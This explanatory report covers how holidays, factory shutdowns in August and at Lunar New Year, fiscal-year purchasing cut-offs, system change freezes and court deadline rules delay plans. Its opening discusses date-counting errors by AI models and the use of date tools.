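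Training helped the small models, but mostly on questions like those they had been trained on. After training on 60,011 template questions, four of them got 75 to 87 percent of new template questions right. The three with usable results on both kinds of question got only 37 to 45 percent of the realistic ones right. Requests for plans look more like the realistic questions, and they vary more.

Counting errors are often small, but near a closure even a small one can cause a long delay. In the first section's example, an assistant that miscounted by one day and recommended starting on 20 July instead of 19 July would delay the review by a month.

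A date tool prevents most arithmetic errors. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes three simple tools, which add days to a date, count the days between two dates, and give the day of the week. The paper explains that counting within a month is easy, but month boundaries, leap years and weekdays make mental calculation unreliable. For example, there are 14 days from 25 February to 10 March 2024 because 2024 was a leap year.

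These tools count every day, however, including weekends and holidays. If an assistant adds ten days to 19 July 2027, the tool correctly returns 29 July, but that is only the ninth working day, counting 19 July as the first. To count working days, the assistant needs a tool that skips weekends and a given list of closures, or has to write a program that does.

CivilTime-Bench tests small or inexpensive models and leaves larger reasoning models to future work, so its scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Comparable results for those models seem to be missing. The nearest evidence is the Bangla planning test described earlier, in which GPT-6.1 Sol made few mistakes. Some of the test's problems required finding the earliest suitable working day, so a strong current model can probably count accurately from a complete list of closures. But a model with that skill would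 still schedule the London answer for 28 December if its instructions didn't mention the bank holiday and it didn't check.

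## Factory and supplier shutdowns in August and at Lunar New Year

Most factory shutdowns are harder to look up than the bank holiday in the London example, because each company chooses its own dates and no government lists them. Italy's only public holiday in August is on the 15th, which is a Sunday in 2027, so a calendar of Italian public holidays shows 22 ordinary working days that month, even though many Italian factories will be shut for two or three weeks.

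Only the supplier can give the exact shutdown dates, but a planner can use published figures to decide which suppliers to ask and to judge whether a promise to deliver in mid-August is believable.

### Why whole factories close together

A production line needs someone at every station. If workers took their summer leave at different times, a few absences could stop the line repeatedly, so factories often lose less output by sending everyone away at once. Engineers can also use the break to service machines or refit a line for a new model. Once a firm's suppliers and customers close in August, the firm has little reason to stay open, because materials stop arriving and nobody is there to accept its deliveries.

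Summer factory closures in Italy, France and Spain fall mainly in August, with Italian closures centred on 15 August. Nordic closures fall mainly in July, and many Nordic firms are back at work by the time Italian ones close. A part that goes from a Swedish foundry to an Italian machine shop can therefore be delayed by two closures in a row. German plants close at various times in July and August, and the share of closures in each month changes from year to year.

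### What unadjusted production figures show

The table shows Italian industrial output in the summer of 2024, where 100 is the monthly average for 2021. The data come from Istat, Italy's statistics office, and appear in *Produzione industriale*, a set of tables from Federmeccanica, the federation of Italian engineering firms.

| Output, 2024 | July | August | September | Change, July to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
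| All industry, unadjusted | 106.0 | 62.8 | 97.9 | −41% |
| Vehicles and trailers | 91.6 | 29.6 | 85.6 | −68% |
| Basic metals | 91.4 | 35.3 | 90.4 | −61% |
| Metal products | 102.9 | 44.4 | 92.8 | −57% |
| Machinery | 108.6 | 52.4 | 102.5 | −52% |
| Electronics and instruments | 115.7 | 65.2 | 112.3 | −44% |
| Industry outside metalworking and engineering | 105.8 | 73.3 | 96.6 | −31% |
| All industry, seasonally adjusted | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0% |

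August had 21 working days and July had 23, which explains a fall in output of only about 9 percent. At July's daily rate, vehicle makers would have produced August's output in about seven and a half working days. On average, they therefore lost between 13 and 14 working days, or nearly three weeks. Some plants may have closed for the whole month and others hardly at all, so the average can't replace a supplier's own dates.

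The drop for industry as a whole was slightly smaller in earlier years, at 34 percent in 2022 and 35 percent in 2023. When Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation, surveyed its large members one August, about 60 percent expected output to fall because of the summer closures. A month later, more than three quarters expected it to rise.

Italian industry seems to stop and restart quickly around the August closure. Output per working day was about the same in July, September and October 2024, which shows no sign of a long slowdown before or after it, although a monthly total could hide a slow last week of July.

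### Why adjusted figures hide the closure

In the last row of the table, output is the same in July and August. That row is seasonally adjusted, which Istat's *Produzione industriale* (2025) defines as removing fluctuations due to weather, custom, law and similar causes. The August shutdown is one of those customs. In its simplest form, the adjustment is a division:

adjusted output = unadjusted output ÷ usual level for that month

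The Italian figures imply a usual level of about 0.67 for August 2024, because 62.8 divided by 0.67 is roughly 94. Economists use the adjusted series to see whether industry is growing, but a planner who wants to know whether the factory will be staffed needs the unadjusted one.

News reports usually give seasonally adjusted figures. *En août 2024, la production manufacturière est en nette hausse (+1,6 %)* (2024), from Insee, the French statistics office, reports that manufacturing output rose in August. Because that figure is seasonally adjusted, French factories could still have produced much less in August than in July.

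Year-on-year comparisons can mislead in the same way. According to SteelOrbis' *Italian crude steel production up 7.3 percent in August 2025* (2025), Italian steelmakers produced 1.726 million tonnes in July and 0.821 million in August. The 7.3 percent rise is from August 2024, when most of them were also on holiday.

Some statistics offices also publish a "calendar adjusted" series, which adjusts for working days and public holidays but leaves the summer shutdown in, so it is nearly as useful to a planner as unadjusted data. For August 2025, Statistics Austria (2025) put output of capital goods, such as machinery, at 101.5 after seasonal adjustment and 83.9 after calendar adjustment alone.

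### Germany in August 2025

Even so, a shutdown can show up in seasonally adjusted figures if it comes at an unusual time. After seasonal adjustment, German industrial output fell 4.3 percent and car production fell 18.5 percent from July to August 2025, according to *Production in August 2025* (2025), a release from the federal statistics office, Destatis. Destatis said that annual plant closures and production changeovers might explain at least part of the fall in car production.

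In the Commerzbank research note *Germany*, Solveen (2025) attributed the drop in German industrial output mainly to a drop in car production caused by relatively late factory holidays. The carmakers' association had reported unusually many plant holidays in August, more than the seasonal adjustment allowed for.

Suppose carmakers usually produce 80 cars in August for every 100 in an average month. Seasonal adjustment divides August output by 0.8, so a normal August comes out as 100. If several plants move a week of holiday from July to August and output drops to 65, the adjusted figure is 81, a fall of 19 percent. That fall is measured against a normal August, so it doesn't show how much less the plants made than in July.

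Factory holidays don't explain the whole decline. Output outside the car industry also fell, by 2.5 percent, and Solveen said the summer holidays may have played a role there. Machinery output fell 6.2 percent after rising 9.2 percent the month before.

The unadjusted count supports the explanation for cars. *Car production declined in August* (2025), from the carmakers' association VDA, put production at 237,600 cars, 21 percent fewer than in August 2024. VDA attributed the drop mainly to factory holidays, which fell largely in August in 2025, and added that the month had one fewer working day.

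The holidays shifted again the next year. Car production fell 5.4 percent from July to August 2026 after adjustment. Destatis' *Produktion im August 2026* (2026) reports that VDA attributed part of the drop to even more of the plant holidays falling in August than in 2025. German states change their school holidays from year to year, which may be one reason plants move theirs. A buyer who expects a German supplier to close on last year's dates could be wrong by weeks.

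### The official dates of Lunar New Year

Lunar New Year is usually the longest interruption of the year for buyers of goods made in China. People working from last year's plan can easily get the date wrong, and so can the AI models described in the previous section.

China's official Lunar New Year holiday ran from 15 to 23 February in 2026. In 2027 it runs ten days earlier, from Friday 5 to Saturday 13 February, according to the annual holiday notice from the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet (*国务院办公厅关于2027年部分节假日安排的通知*, 2026). Sunday 31 January and Sunday 14 February are working days to make up for part of the break.

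Scheduling software set to a Monday-to-Friday week will miss those working Sundays. Suppose an office in Shanghai that follows the official calendar starts a job that takes ten working days on Monday 25 January 2027. It works Monday to Friday, then Sunday, then Monday to Thursday, and finishes on 4 February, the last day before the holiday. A calendar that includes the holiday but omits the working Sundays puts the finish on 15 February.

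The government chooses the make-up days each year, so they can't be calculated from the lunar calendar. In 2026 they were Saturday 14 and Saturday 28 February. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国明年春节连休九天 为近年调休天数最少年份* (2026), the rules since 2025 have generally limited the run of working days before or after a holiday to six, but that still leaves several possible dates. The notice for 2027 came out on 5 November 2026, so an assistant whose training data end before then has to look up the 2027 dates.

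Factories may not keep to the official holiday dates. The State Council's notice encourages employers and staff to extend the holiday with paid leave. In Vietnam, the official Tet holiday runs from 4 to 10 February 2027, but SGGP's *Civil Servants to receive 7 consecutive days off* explains that employers outside the public sector set their own schedules. *Nine extended holidays announced for Taiwan in 2027* (Lai and Lo, 2026) reports that Taiwan's seven-day break likewise comes from a calendar that applies only to public servants and state-run enterprises.

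### From the last order to full output

Most published accounts of what happens around the holiday come from freight companies and trade writers. Their figures are industry estimates, and the freight companies sell services to people worried about delays. The accounts give broadly the same order of events but differ more on how long each stage lasts.

The disruption begins before Lunar New Year, when buyers order early to get their goods before the break and fill suppliers' capacity. Hinds (2026) writes in *How Lunar New Year Disrupts Electronics Manufacturing and PCB Supply Chains* that some suppliers then stop taking new orders, while others accept only confirmed orders already in their queue. Smaller makers of circuit boards may keep accepting orders without disclosing the true lead time until the holiday has begun, so an accepted order may not ship before the closure.

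Production slows next, as workers leave for their home towns. FedEx's *Lunar New Year Logistics* (2026) estimates that this can start up to a month before the holiday, whereas Hinds cites an estimate of one to two weeks. Shipping demand rises at the same time, so an order finished on time can still miss the last ship. FedEx says that sea freight rates can rise by 20 to 30 percent and that buyers may struggle to book space.

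FedEx estimates that factories close for about seven to ten days at Lunar New Year, and that some stay closed for as long as three weeks. The official Chinese holiday covers a seven-day closure but less than half of a three-week one.

Reopening can be slow. DHL's *Post-Chinese New Year Factory Restart* (2026) explains that managers tend to return first. Some workers extend their leave and others never come back, so factories have to recruit and train replacements. Staff also have to inspect and recalibrate idle machines, and a factory with a full workforce may still be waiting for parts from its suppliers.

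For 2026, DHL estimated that factories would be at 30 to 35 percent of capacity in the last days of February, 50 to 60 percent in the first week of March and 80 to 90 percent in the second. New orders also wait behind the backlog, so a job that normally takes three weeks may take five or six.

Even without a backlog, the slow restart can delay an order. If a ten-day job starts on Wednesday 25 February 2026, when DHL expected factories to reopen, and the factory works the official make-up Saturday, the job would finish on Monday 9 March at full speed. If progress instead matches the middle of DHL's ranges, the factory would complete 1.3 days' worth of work by the end of February, 2.75 in the first week of March and 4.25 in the second, then finish the remaining 1.7 on Tuesday 17 March. This assumes that every order slows down equally, but a supplier with half its staff could put an urgent order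 first.

The percentages are less precise than they look. DHL doesn't explain how it got them, and it addresses readers in "late February or early March", so those for mid-March were probably forecasts. It also puts full recovery in mid-March in one place and late March in another. Official monthly data can't resolve this as Istat's figures do for Italy, because China's statistics office combines industrial output for January and February into a single figure.

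Lunar New Year comes 11 days earlier in 2027 than in 2026. If factories follow the pattern DHL described, the stages will move forward by about the same amount:

| Stage | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Production starts to slow | mid-January | early January |
| Official holiday | 15–23 February | 5–13 February |
| Restart at 30–35% of capacity | 25–28 February | 14–17 February |
| 50–60% of capacity | 1–7 March | 18–24 February |
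| 80–90% of capacity | 8–15 March | 25 February–4 March |
| Full capacity at most factories | late March | mid-March |

Apart from the official holidays, these dates are only a starting point to discuss with the supplier. Sea freight from China adds between 14 and more than 40 days, depending on the route.

Hinds recommends planning for Lunar New Year 8 to 12 weeks ahead, which for 2027 means starting between 13 November and 11 December 2026. FedEx suggests ordering important stock three to four months ahead where possible, so a buyer who waits for the official notice in November may already be late.

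Buying from another country may shorten the closure but won't necessarily avoid it. FedEx lists official holidays of two days in Singapore and Malaysia, three or four in South Korea, and five to nine in Vietnam. SupplyChainBrain's *Forecasting for Lunar New Year*, written by a procurement consultant, says that factory closures in Vietnam can run longer, and that many products assembled closer to the buyer still contain Asian parts. A firm in Poland may be open all February but unable to finish an order because it is waiting for a connector from Shenzhen.

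### Other long closures

China has a second week-long holiday, often called Golden Week, in autumn. In 2027 it runs from Friday 1 to Thursday 7 October, with Sunday 26 September and Saturday 9 October as working days. The Labour Day break runs from 1 to 5 May, with Saturday 8 May as a working day.

In 2027, the public holidays in Japan's Golden Week fall on Thursday 29 April and from Monday 3 to Wednesday 5 May, so Friday 30 April is the only working day in a seven-day stretch. Firms that give staff that Friday off will be closed for all seven days, which overlap with the Chinese Labour Day break. Many Japanese factories also close for several days in mid-August for Obon, a festival for honouring ancestors. Obon isn't a public holiday, so it won't be on an official list of holidays.

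In Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, the summer break comes at the end of the year. Many firms close shortly before Christmas and some don't reopen until mid-January. A European planner who expects everyone back on the first Monday of January may lose another week or two.

Ramadan usually brings shorter hours rather than a closure. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the law cuts the private-sector working day by two hours, so a job that normally takes ten eight-hour days runs into a fourteenth day. In 2027 Ramadan should last from about 8 February to 9 March, depending on the sighting of the moon, and the Eid al-Fitr holiday follows it. A buyer with suppliers in Dubai and Shenzhen could find both slow for most of February.

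### What to ask the supplier

"Are you closed for the holiday?" is a poor question, because a supplier can truthfully give the official dates and leave out the weeks of reduced output on either side. FedEx and DHL both publish questions for buyers, and four dates cover most of what a planner needs:

- What is the last day I can order and still have the goods leave before you close? This is the cut-off date for the order. It may be earlier than the last day on which the supplier accepts orders, since some of those will wait until after the break.
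- When does your last shipment leave? The last day of production is a different date, and finished goods may sit in the warehouse if no carrier collects them.
- When does production restart? The office may answer emails several days before anyone is back on the line.
- When do you expect to be at full output? DHL advises buyers to ask about staffing and current capacity as well, because a reopening date alone says little about when an order will move.

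It also helps to ask when the supplier's own suppliers close and whom to contact during the break. A shipping date for the particular order is the most useful thing to ask for, since the supplier knows which orders are ahead of it. DHL suggests recording what each supplier promised and what happened. After a year or two, that record will be better evidence about the supplier than an industry estimate.

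Suppose a factory in Shenzhen replies that its cut-off date is Friday 8 January 2027, its last shipment leaves on 29 January, production restarts on 17 February and full output returns on 8 March. An order placed on Monday 11 January has missed the cut-off, although the official holiday is three and a half weeks away.

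## Fiscal year-ends, purchasing cut-offs and year-end freezes

Most organisations budget by the fiscal year, and many purchasing offices stop accepting new requests weeks or months before it ends. Their staff are still at work, so a calendar of holidays and shutdowns doesn't show this delay. A buyer who missed the Shenzhen factory's cut-off on 8 January, for example, may have chosen the goods in November and spent December waiting for someone to release the money.

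Fiscal years end on different dates:

| Last day of the fiscal year | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Many companies; the governments of China, France and Germany |
| 31 March | The governments of the UK, Japan, India and Canada; many Japanese companies |
| 30 June | The Australian government; most US states and many US universities |
| 31 August | The state of Texas and its public universities |
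| 30 September | The US federal government |

Companies can choose other dates, and many retailers end their year around the end of January, once the Christmas trade is over.

Fiscal year names can also mislead. The US government names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, while Japan uses the one in which it begins. Fiscal year 2027 therefore began on 1 October 2026 for the US government but begins on 1 April 2027 in Japan. A user who asks an assistant for delivery "before the end of FY2027" should name the organisation, especially as models tend to give American answers when the user doesn't name a country.

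### From request to invoice

Suppose a university department wants a $20,000 microscope and has to invite bids for it. Using the dates in Missouri State University's *Fiscal Year-End Deadlines*, for the year ending 30 June 2027, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The department enters a request in the purchasing system and approves it. For a purchase of this size, it has until Friday 14 May.
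2. Someone checks that the budget has $20,000 left. A request can get stuck here. At the University of Alaska, according to Axx (2026), in *FY26 Purchase Requisition and Change Order Cut-Off Dates*, the purchasing office deletes requests if nobody resolves a shortage of funds.
3. The purchasing office invites bids and compares them. For orders above $100,000, advertising alone takes one to two weeks, and the university's governors have to approve the purchase at a scheduled meeting.
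4. The university and the supplier agree a contract. Other offices may need to review it: UT Austin's *2025 2026 fiscal year end purchasing requisition deadlines* mentions contract, grant and risk reviews.
5. The purchasing office issues the order. If it does so by 30 June, the order reserves money from the old year.
6. The supplier delivers the microscope and sends an invoice. The university pays from the old year's money if the microscope arrived by 30 June, and otherwise from the new year's.

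The order must be placed by 30 June, but the office sets a much earlier deadline for the request because it needs the weeks in between for the bids and the contract. If the department submits its request on Monday 17 May, one working day late, it will probably have to submit a new one in the next fiscal year. The university expects to open next year's budgets on or after 1 July, so the new request would have to wait at least 45 days.

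Some buyers also require delivery before the year ends. SUNY Delhi's *2026-2027 (Current Fiscal Year) Purchasing Deadlines* allows requests until 28 May 2027 but requires the goods to be on campus four weeks later, by 25 June. Missouri State University estimates delivery at one to two weeks for stock items and two to ten weeks for items a supplier has to make. An instrument with a five-week lead time, requested from Delhi's purchasing office on 28 May, would arrive too late even if the office ordered it that day.

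### Published cut-off dates

Purchases that need more work have earlier deadlines. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) buys computing and telecommunications for the US military. The table compares the university's dates with some of those in DISA's *End of Fiscal Year (FY) Cut-Off Instructions and Dates*.

| Buyer | Type of purchase | Last day for requests | Days before year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
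| DISA | Agreements to develop prototypes, under $100 million | 4 May 2026 | 149 |
| DISA | Services under $10 million, with competition between firms that already hold contracts | 27 May 2026 | 126 |
| DISA | Products over $10 million, open market | 1 July 2026 | 91 |
| DISA | Products under $10 million, open market | 29 July 2026 | 63 |
| DISA | Adding money to a contract without renegotiating it | 22 September 2026 | 8 |
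| Missouri State University | Bids, $100,000 and above | 23 April 2027 | 68 |
| Missouri State University | Bids, $25,000 to $99,000 | 12 May 2027 | 49 |
| Missouri State University | Bids, $10,000 to $25,000 | 14 May 2027 | 47 |
| Missouri State University | No bids needed | 4 June 2027 | 26 |

Some universities set a much earlier deadline than Missouri State for their largest tenders. The University of Colorado's medical campus wanted requests of $500,000 or more by 1 February for a fiscal year ending on 30 June (CU Anschutz, *Fiscal Year End Deadlines*, 2026).

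A published deadline can also be later than the date a planner needs. DISA counts a request as on time only if it arrives with funding, and suggests allowing another 10 to 14 business days to get that funding from the finance office. For the deadline of 27 May 2026, a team that allowed 14 business days, not counting Memorial Day, had to start by 6 May.

Buyers handle late requests differently. In DISA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Contract Requirements Schedule* (2026), the agency's director promised strict enforcement. The agency requires a senior official's signature and a separate approval for a late request. If it refuses the request, the requester can submit it again for a contract after 9 October.

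Farmingdale State College in New York authorised no purchases of any kind after 20 May, nearly six weeks before its fiscal year ended, according to its *Year-End Purchasing Procedures* (2026). Virginia's community colleges are more lenient. Their purchasing centre moves unfinished requests into the next year so that departments don't have to start again, according to VCCS Shared Services Center's *2026 Fiscal Year End Memo* (2026).

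### The last week of the federal year

The most detailed study of year-end purchasing, Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2013), examines how much agencies spend and how well. It covers 14.6 million US federal contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies have to commit most of their annual money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury. They committed 8.7 percent of the year's contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

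The number of contracts rose much less than spending. The last week had 3.5 percent of them, a little under twice as many as an average week, so the typical late contract was larger. Spending on construction, office furniture and IT rose most, because agencies can often choose when to buy them. Spending on fuel rose very little, because agencies are not allowed to use this year's money to stock up for the next.

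Liebman and Mahoney explain the surge with a simple model. An agency has a budget *B* and chooses how much to spend in the first half of the year (*x*₁) and in the second (*x*₂), so as to maximise

α₁v(*x*₁) + E[α₂v(*x*₂)], where *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *B*

v is the value of what the agency buys, with each extra dollar adding less, and α is how pressing its needs are in that half of the year. In the first half, the agency knows α₁ but has only an expectation (E) of α₂. Under common assumptions about v, it holds some money back in case of an emergency. If no emergency comes, it spends the reserve before the money expires, even on things it wouldn't have bought in spring.

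Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large IT projects worth $130 billion to test whether year-end spending went to worse projects. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and combine cost, timeliness and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that scored below 4 accounted for 48.7 percent of spending on projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year, compared with 8.6 percent for projects that began during the rest of the year.

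They then used an ordered logit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to compare the projects, controlling for year, agency and project type. The odds of a lower rating were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as high for last-week spending, depending on the controls. Some very large projects with low ratings account for part of this difference. When every project counts equally, 10.6 percent of last-week projects scored below 4, compared with 5.7 percent of the others.

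The gap came from the information officers' judgements. Ratings for cost and punctuality alone didn't differ significantly, but those ratings are less informative because agencies can reset a milestone after missing it. So the study gives no good evidence that projects begun in the last week ran later than others.

Liebman and Mahoney also checked whether the officials were marking down projects because they remembered the year-end rush. That is unlikely, because the gap was similar for officials who had joined the agency recently and were less likely to know when a project began.

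The Justice Department was an exception. Since 1992 it has had permission to carry some unused money over and spend it on IT and related projects in later years. It committed only 3.4 percent of its IT spending in the last week, compared with 9.3 percent of its other spending. At other agencies, the figures were 12.1 percent for IT and 8.5 percent for everything else. Subtracting one gap from the other gives an estimate of what the permission changed:

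(3.4 − 9.3) − (12.1 − 8.5) = −9.5 percentage points

This is good evidence that expiring money causes much of the surge. The evidence that carrying money over improves quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 projects in the data, the highest rated, began in the last week.

### Why offices refuse requests in their busiest weeks

An office can sign far more contracts than usual in the last week of the fiscal year and still refuse every new request, because those contracts began as requests weeks or months earlier. New requests would compete for the same staff, and the office could lose money that expires on a fixed date.

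The University of Alaska's office closed to new requests at 4 pm on Friday 19 June 2026, except for emergencies, but kept working until 30 June. Axx explains that its deadlines also covered grants and other restricted money that didn't expire in June, because so many purchases were being made with money that did. The year-end freeze can therefore delay a research team's purchases even if its grant runs for another two years.

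Some offices slow purchasing without stopping it. In *Fiscal Year Cut-Off Dates*, Steele (2026) assured Georgia's state bodies that they didn't have to stop buying, but said the state's purchasing division would concentrate on existing projects and on complex new ones that had to finish by 30 June. The slowdown in the University of Oregon's *Year End Deadlines* begins even earlier, with the office unable to promise to meet any rush request from April to the end of June.

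Liebman and Mahoney didn't measure how long a new request waits, and good figures are hard to find. *How Long Does It Take to Award a Government Contract?* (Gill and Hawkins, 2021) listed the time left in the fiscal year among the factors earlier research had not explored.

The usual official measure of how long contracts take to award leaves out any wait before the buyer invites offers. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) found that, counting from that invitation, the US defence department took a median of 29 days to award contracts worth between $250,000 and $50 million in fiscal year 2022, and 255 days for larger ones. If an office receives a request in August and invites offers in October, these figures leave out the two months in between.

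Published deadlines at least let a planner calculate the minimum delay. If a department at SUNY Delhi has a request ready on Tuesday 1 June 2027, the first working day after the cut-off, nobody will start on it until about 6 July. Normal processing then adds to those five weeks. At Radford University, it takes 7 to 45 days, according to the university's *year end schedule*.

### The slow start of the next year

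Requests that miss the cut-off arrive together when the new fiscal year opens, and the money may not be available yet because finance staff first have to load the new budgets into the purchasing system. Some offices let departments submit requests early. UT Austin, whose fiscal year begins on 1 September, expected to accept some requests from early August 2026, but only for services that had to be in place when the year began.

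The US Congress is supposed to pass twelve spending bills before each fiscal year starts, but Liebman and Mahoney note that it never finished them on time between 2000 and 2009. Until the bills pass, agencies depend on a temporary law called a continuing resolution, which mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level.

Fiscal year 2027 began under a temporary law that runs until 11 December 2026. With listed exceptions, the law bars agencies from starting or resuming any project that had no funding in fiscal year 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The defence department may not begin producing new items or raise its production rates. Agencies must also limit their spending to what existing projects need to continue.

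An agency can therefore usually renew last year's maintenance contract in October, but it can't begin a project that appears for the first time in the 2027 budget. A supplier that schedules both to start on 1 October because the new fiscal year begins then would be wrong only about the new project.

IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the twelve bills had become law by 30 November. Another temporary law looked likely, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. If Congress agrees and uses all that time, the new project will start at least six months late.

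This would not be unusual, since Congress has not finished the full-year budget until February or March in recent years (Lieberman, 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*). Even then, agencies may not be able to spend the money right away, because the White House budget office has to release it first (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*).

If Congress passes neither a budget nor a temporary funding law, much of the government shuts down. Agencies went without new funding for 42 days, from 1 October to 11 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A planner can look up when the current temporary law expires but not when Congress will reach the next budget deal, so they have to treat what follows the expiry as a random delay and allow a buffer for it.

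A late budget also makes the following September busier. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay raises the last week's share of the year's spending by about one percentage point, from a base of 9 percent.

### Freezes on computer systems

Many companies stop making changes to their computer systems when a failure would do the most damage. Retailers often do this from November until after Christmas, and finance departments do it while they close the year's accounts. Staff can usually still fix urgent faults and security holes, but new software and upgrades have to wait.

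A supplier may not notice a freeze until the work is finished, because development and testing can continue during it. Suppose a retailer allows no changes from Monday 15 November 2027 to Friday 7 January 2028. An update ready on Friday 12 November can go live that day, but one ready the following Monday has to wait eight weeks, until 10 January. A planner should therefore ask for the last date the customer will install something, as well as when its staff are away.

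Companies seldom publish these dates, because they mostly concern their own staff and suppliers. Apple was an exception until 2020, announcing each year that its App Store would accept no new apps or updates for several days over Christmas.

Purchasing systems also close at year-end. The University of Toronto's system was offline from 5 pm on Tuesday 28 April 2026 until 9 am on Friday 1 May, including two full working days. According to the university's *2026 Fiscal Year-End* (2026), requests for orders of $75,000 or more might not be processed before the shutdown if they arrived after 13 April, so someone who knew only about the two days offline would have underestimated the interruption.

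Switching to new software can lengthen the gap. Georgia planned to replace its purchasing system on 1 July 2026, and Steele told state bodies that all tenders in the old one had to reach the evaluation stage by 4 May. Unless they got an exception, they couldn't use the old system to invite bids during the last eight weeks of the fiscal year.

### When a year-end helps

Agencies that have held money back all year look for ways to spend it in the final weeks, so a proposal that failed in March may succeed in September. A former procurement officer on the US West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call at 9 pm every 30 September. The fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, and the caller asked whether he could use some money in the three hours left on the West Coast. Consistent with his account, spending on contracts under $100,000 rose by 75 percent in the Pacific time zone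 on the last day of the fiscal year.

To benefit, a project needs to be almost ready to order. The University of Alaska advises departments to submit a request for $1 as soon as they know what they need, so that the purchasing office can begin inviting bids before the money is certain. Quotations also have to be up to date. UT Austin, for example, requires valid ones and returns incomplete requests.

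The purchase must also meet a real need of the current year. For example, Liebman and Mahoney explain that the rules forbid an agency from ordering petrol three days before the year ends for monthly delivery throughout the next year.

Suppliers who already have a contract are in the best position. In 2026, DISA stopped taking ordinary requests for open-market products in July, but customers could add spare money to an existing contract until 22 September if the terms didn't need renegotiating.

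## Courts, public offices and absent staff

A purchasing office may refuse new requests near the end of its fiscal year even when it is fully staffed. Court filing deadlines can still apply while the judges are on holiday, so a planner who assumes that a recess pauses them can lose the right to appeal.

The US Supreme Court hears oral arguments only from October to April, but the 90-day limit for asking it to take a case keeps running all summer. If a lower court enters its judgment on Wednesday 30 June 2027, the losing party's request is due on 28 September, six days before the next term opens. In Italy, by contrast, most court deadlines stop throughout August.

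### One deadline in three countries

Suppose a court gives a company 20 days to answer a document. The due date depends on the country and on when the document arrives:

| Document received | US federal court | Italy | Spain (Madrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 7 June 2027 | Mon 28 June | Mon 28 June | Mon 5 July |
| Mon 19 July 2027 | Mon 9 August | Wed 8 September | Wed 15 September |

The three dates are at most a week apart in June, but in July the company has three weeks to answer in the United States and more than eight in Spain.

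The American count follows Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers*. The count starts the day after the document arrives and includes weekends and holidays. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, the deadline moves to the next day that is none of these. Twenty days from 19 July is Sunday 8 August, so the answer is due on Monday 9 August. If the document had come by post, the company would have three more days, counted from that Monday, which would move the deadline to Thursday 12 August.

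Italian courts also count weekends, so the June dates match. But under a 1969 law, quoted in Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica all’articolo 1 della legge 7 ottobre 1969, n. 742* (2024), time limits in the ordinary and administrative courts stop from 1 to 31 August and resume afterwards. The company uses twelve of its 20 days in July and the other eight in September. A period that would start in August starts on 1 September instead, so a document received on 10 August needs an answer by 20 September.

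In Spain, a procedural period set in days includes only working days, and no day in August counts as a working day. Nine of the twenty working days fall in July and eleven in September. Regional and local holidays are also excluded, which is stated explicitly in a draft reform discussed by CGPE (2021), the national council of Spain's court representatives. In Oviedo, where 8 September is a regional holiday, the answer would be due on 16 September.

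The August court pauses in Spain and Italy both have exceptions. The Madrid bar's guide *Plazos procesales del 1 al 10 de agosto del 2020* (Ilustre Colegio de Abogados de Madrid, 2020) quotes the general rule that August is non-working for all court business except what procedural law declares urgent. Dismissal claims are one exception in Spain, and Italy exempts labour disputes. An employer sued in Italy over a dismissal would therefore have to answer by 9 August, the same day as in the United States.

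A court may also have its own holiday rules. Tribunal Constitucional (2023), a decision of Spain's Constitutional Court on its non-working days, notes that the court's 1982 rules for holiday periods had diverged from those of other courts.

### Longer periods and periods counted backwards

Periods set in months need a different calculation. La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Schema computo termini* (2016) explains that Italian courts count months from date to date and then add the suspended days one by one. Many Italian appeals must be filed within six months of the judgment's publication at the latest. For a judgment published on 15 April 2027, the six months end on 15 October, and adding the 31 days of August moves the deadline to 15 November. For one published on 15 September 2027, the six months don't include August, so the deadline is 15 March 2028.

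Some deadlines are counted backwards from an event. Under Rule 6, a party normally has to serve a written motion at least 14 days before the hearing. If the hearing is on Monday 19 July 2027, 14 days earlier is Monday 5 July, when the courts are closed for Independence Day. The count then continues back to the previous working day, so the motion is due on Friday 2 July. Someone who remembered only that deadlines move to the next working day would serve it on 6 July, four days late.

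A correct rule can still produce a wrong date if the list of holidays contains an error. The Northern District of California's *Court Holidays* lists the New Year holiday for 2028 as 31 December 2026. The year is evidently a slip for 2027, since New Year's Day 2028 is a Saturday and the same page says the court closes on the Friday before when a holiday falls on a Saturday.

### Old rules and late changes

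All three countries have changed their rules, and guides to the old ones remain online. Through 2014, Italy's suspension ran for 46 days, from 1 August to 15 September. The Fondazione Nazionale dei Commercialisti's *Sospensione feriale dei termini processuali* (2015) describes the cut to August alone from 2015, but the 2016 guide to counting months still adds 46 days in one passage. If the company that received its document on 19 July followed the old rule, it would think it had until 23 September, and an answer on that date would be 15 days late.

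The American change can produce a similar error. In civil and criminal cases, courts used to leave weekends and holidays out of periods shorter than 11 days, according to a summary from the Southern District of Texas. They stopped in December 2009. A ten-day period counted from 19 July 2027 would have ended on 2 August under the old method but ends on 29 July under the present one.

In 2022 Spain added 24 December to 6 January to the non-working days for court deadlines, again with exceptions, so a planner using an older guide is more likely to set a date too early than too late. Nobody could have allowed for the first break much in advance. According to Pérez-Llorca's *Inhabilidad de los plazos procesales durante el periodo navideño* (2022), the Senate passed the change on 22 December, the official gazette published it on the 23rd, and the break began on the 24th.

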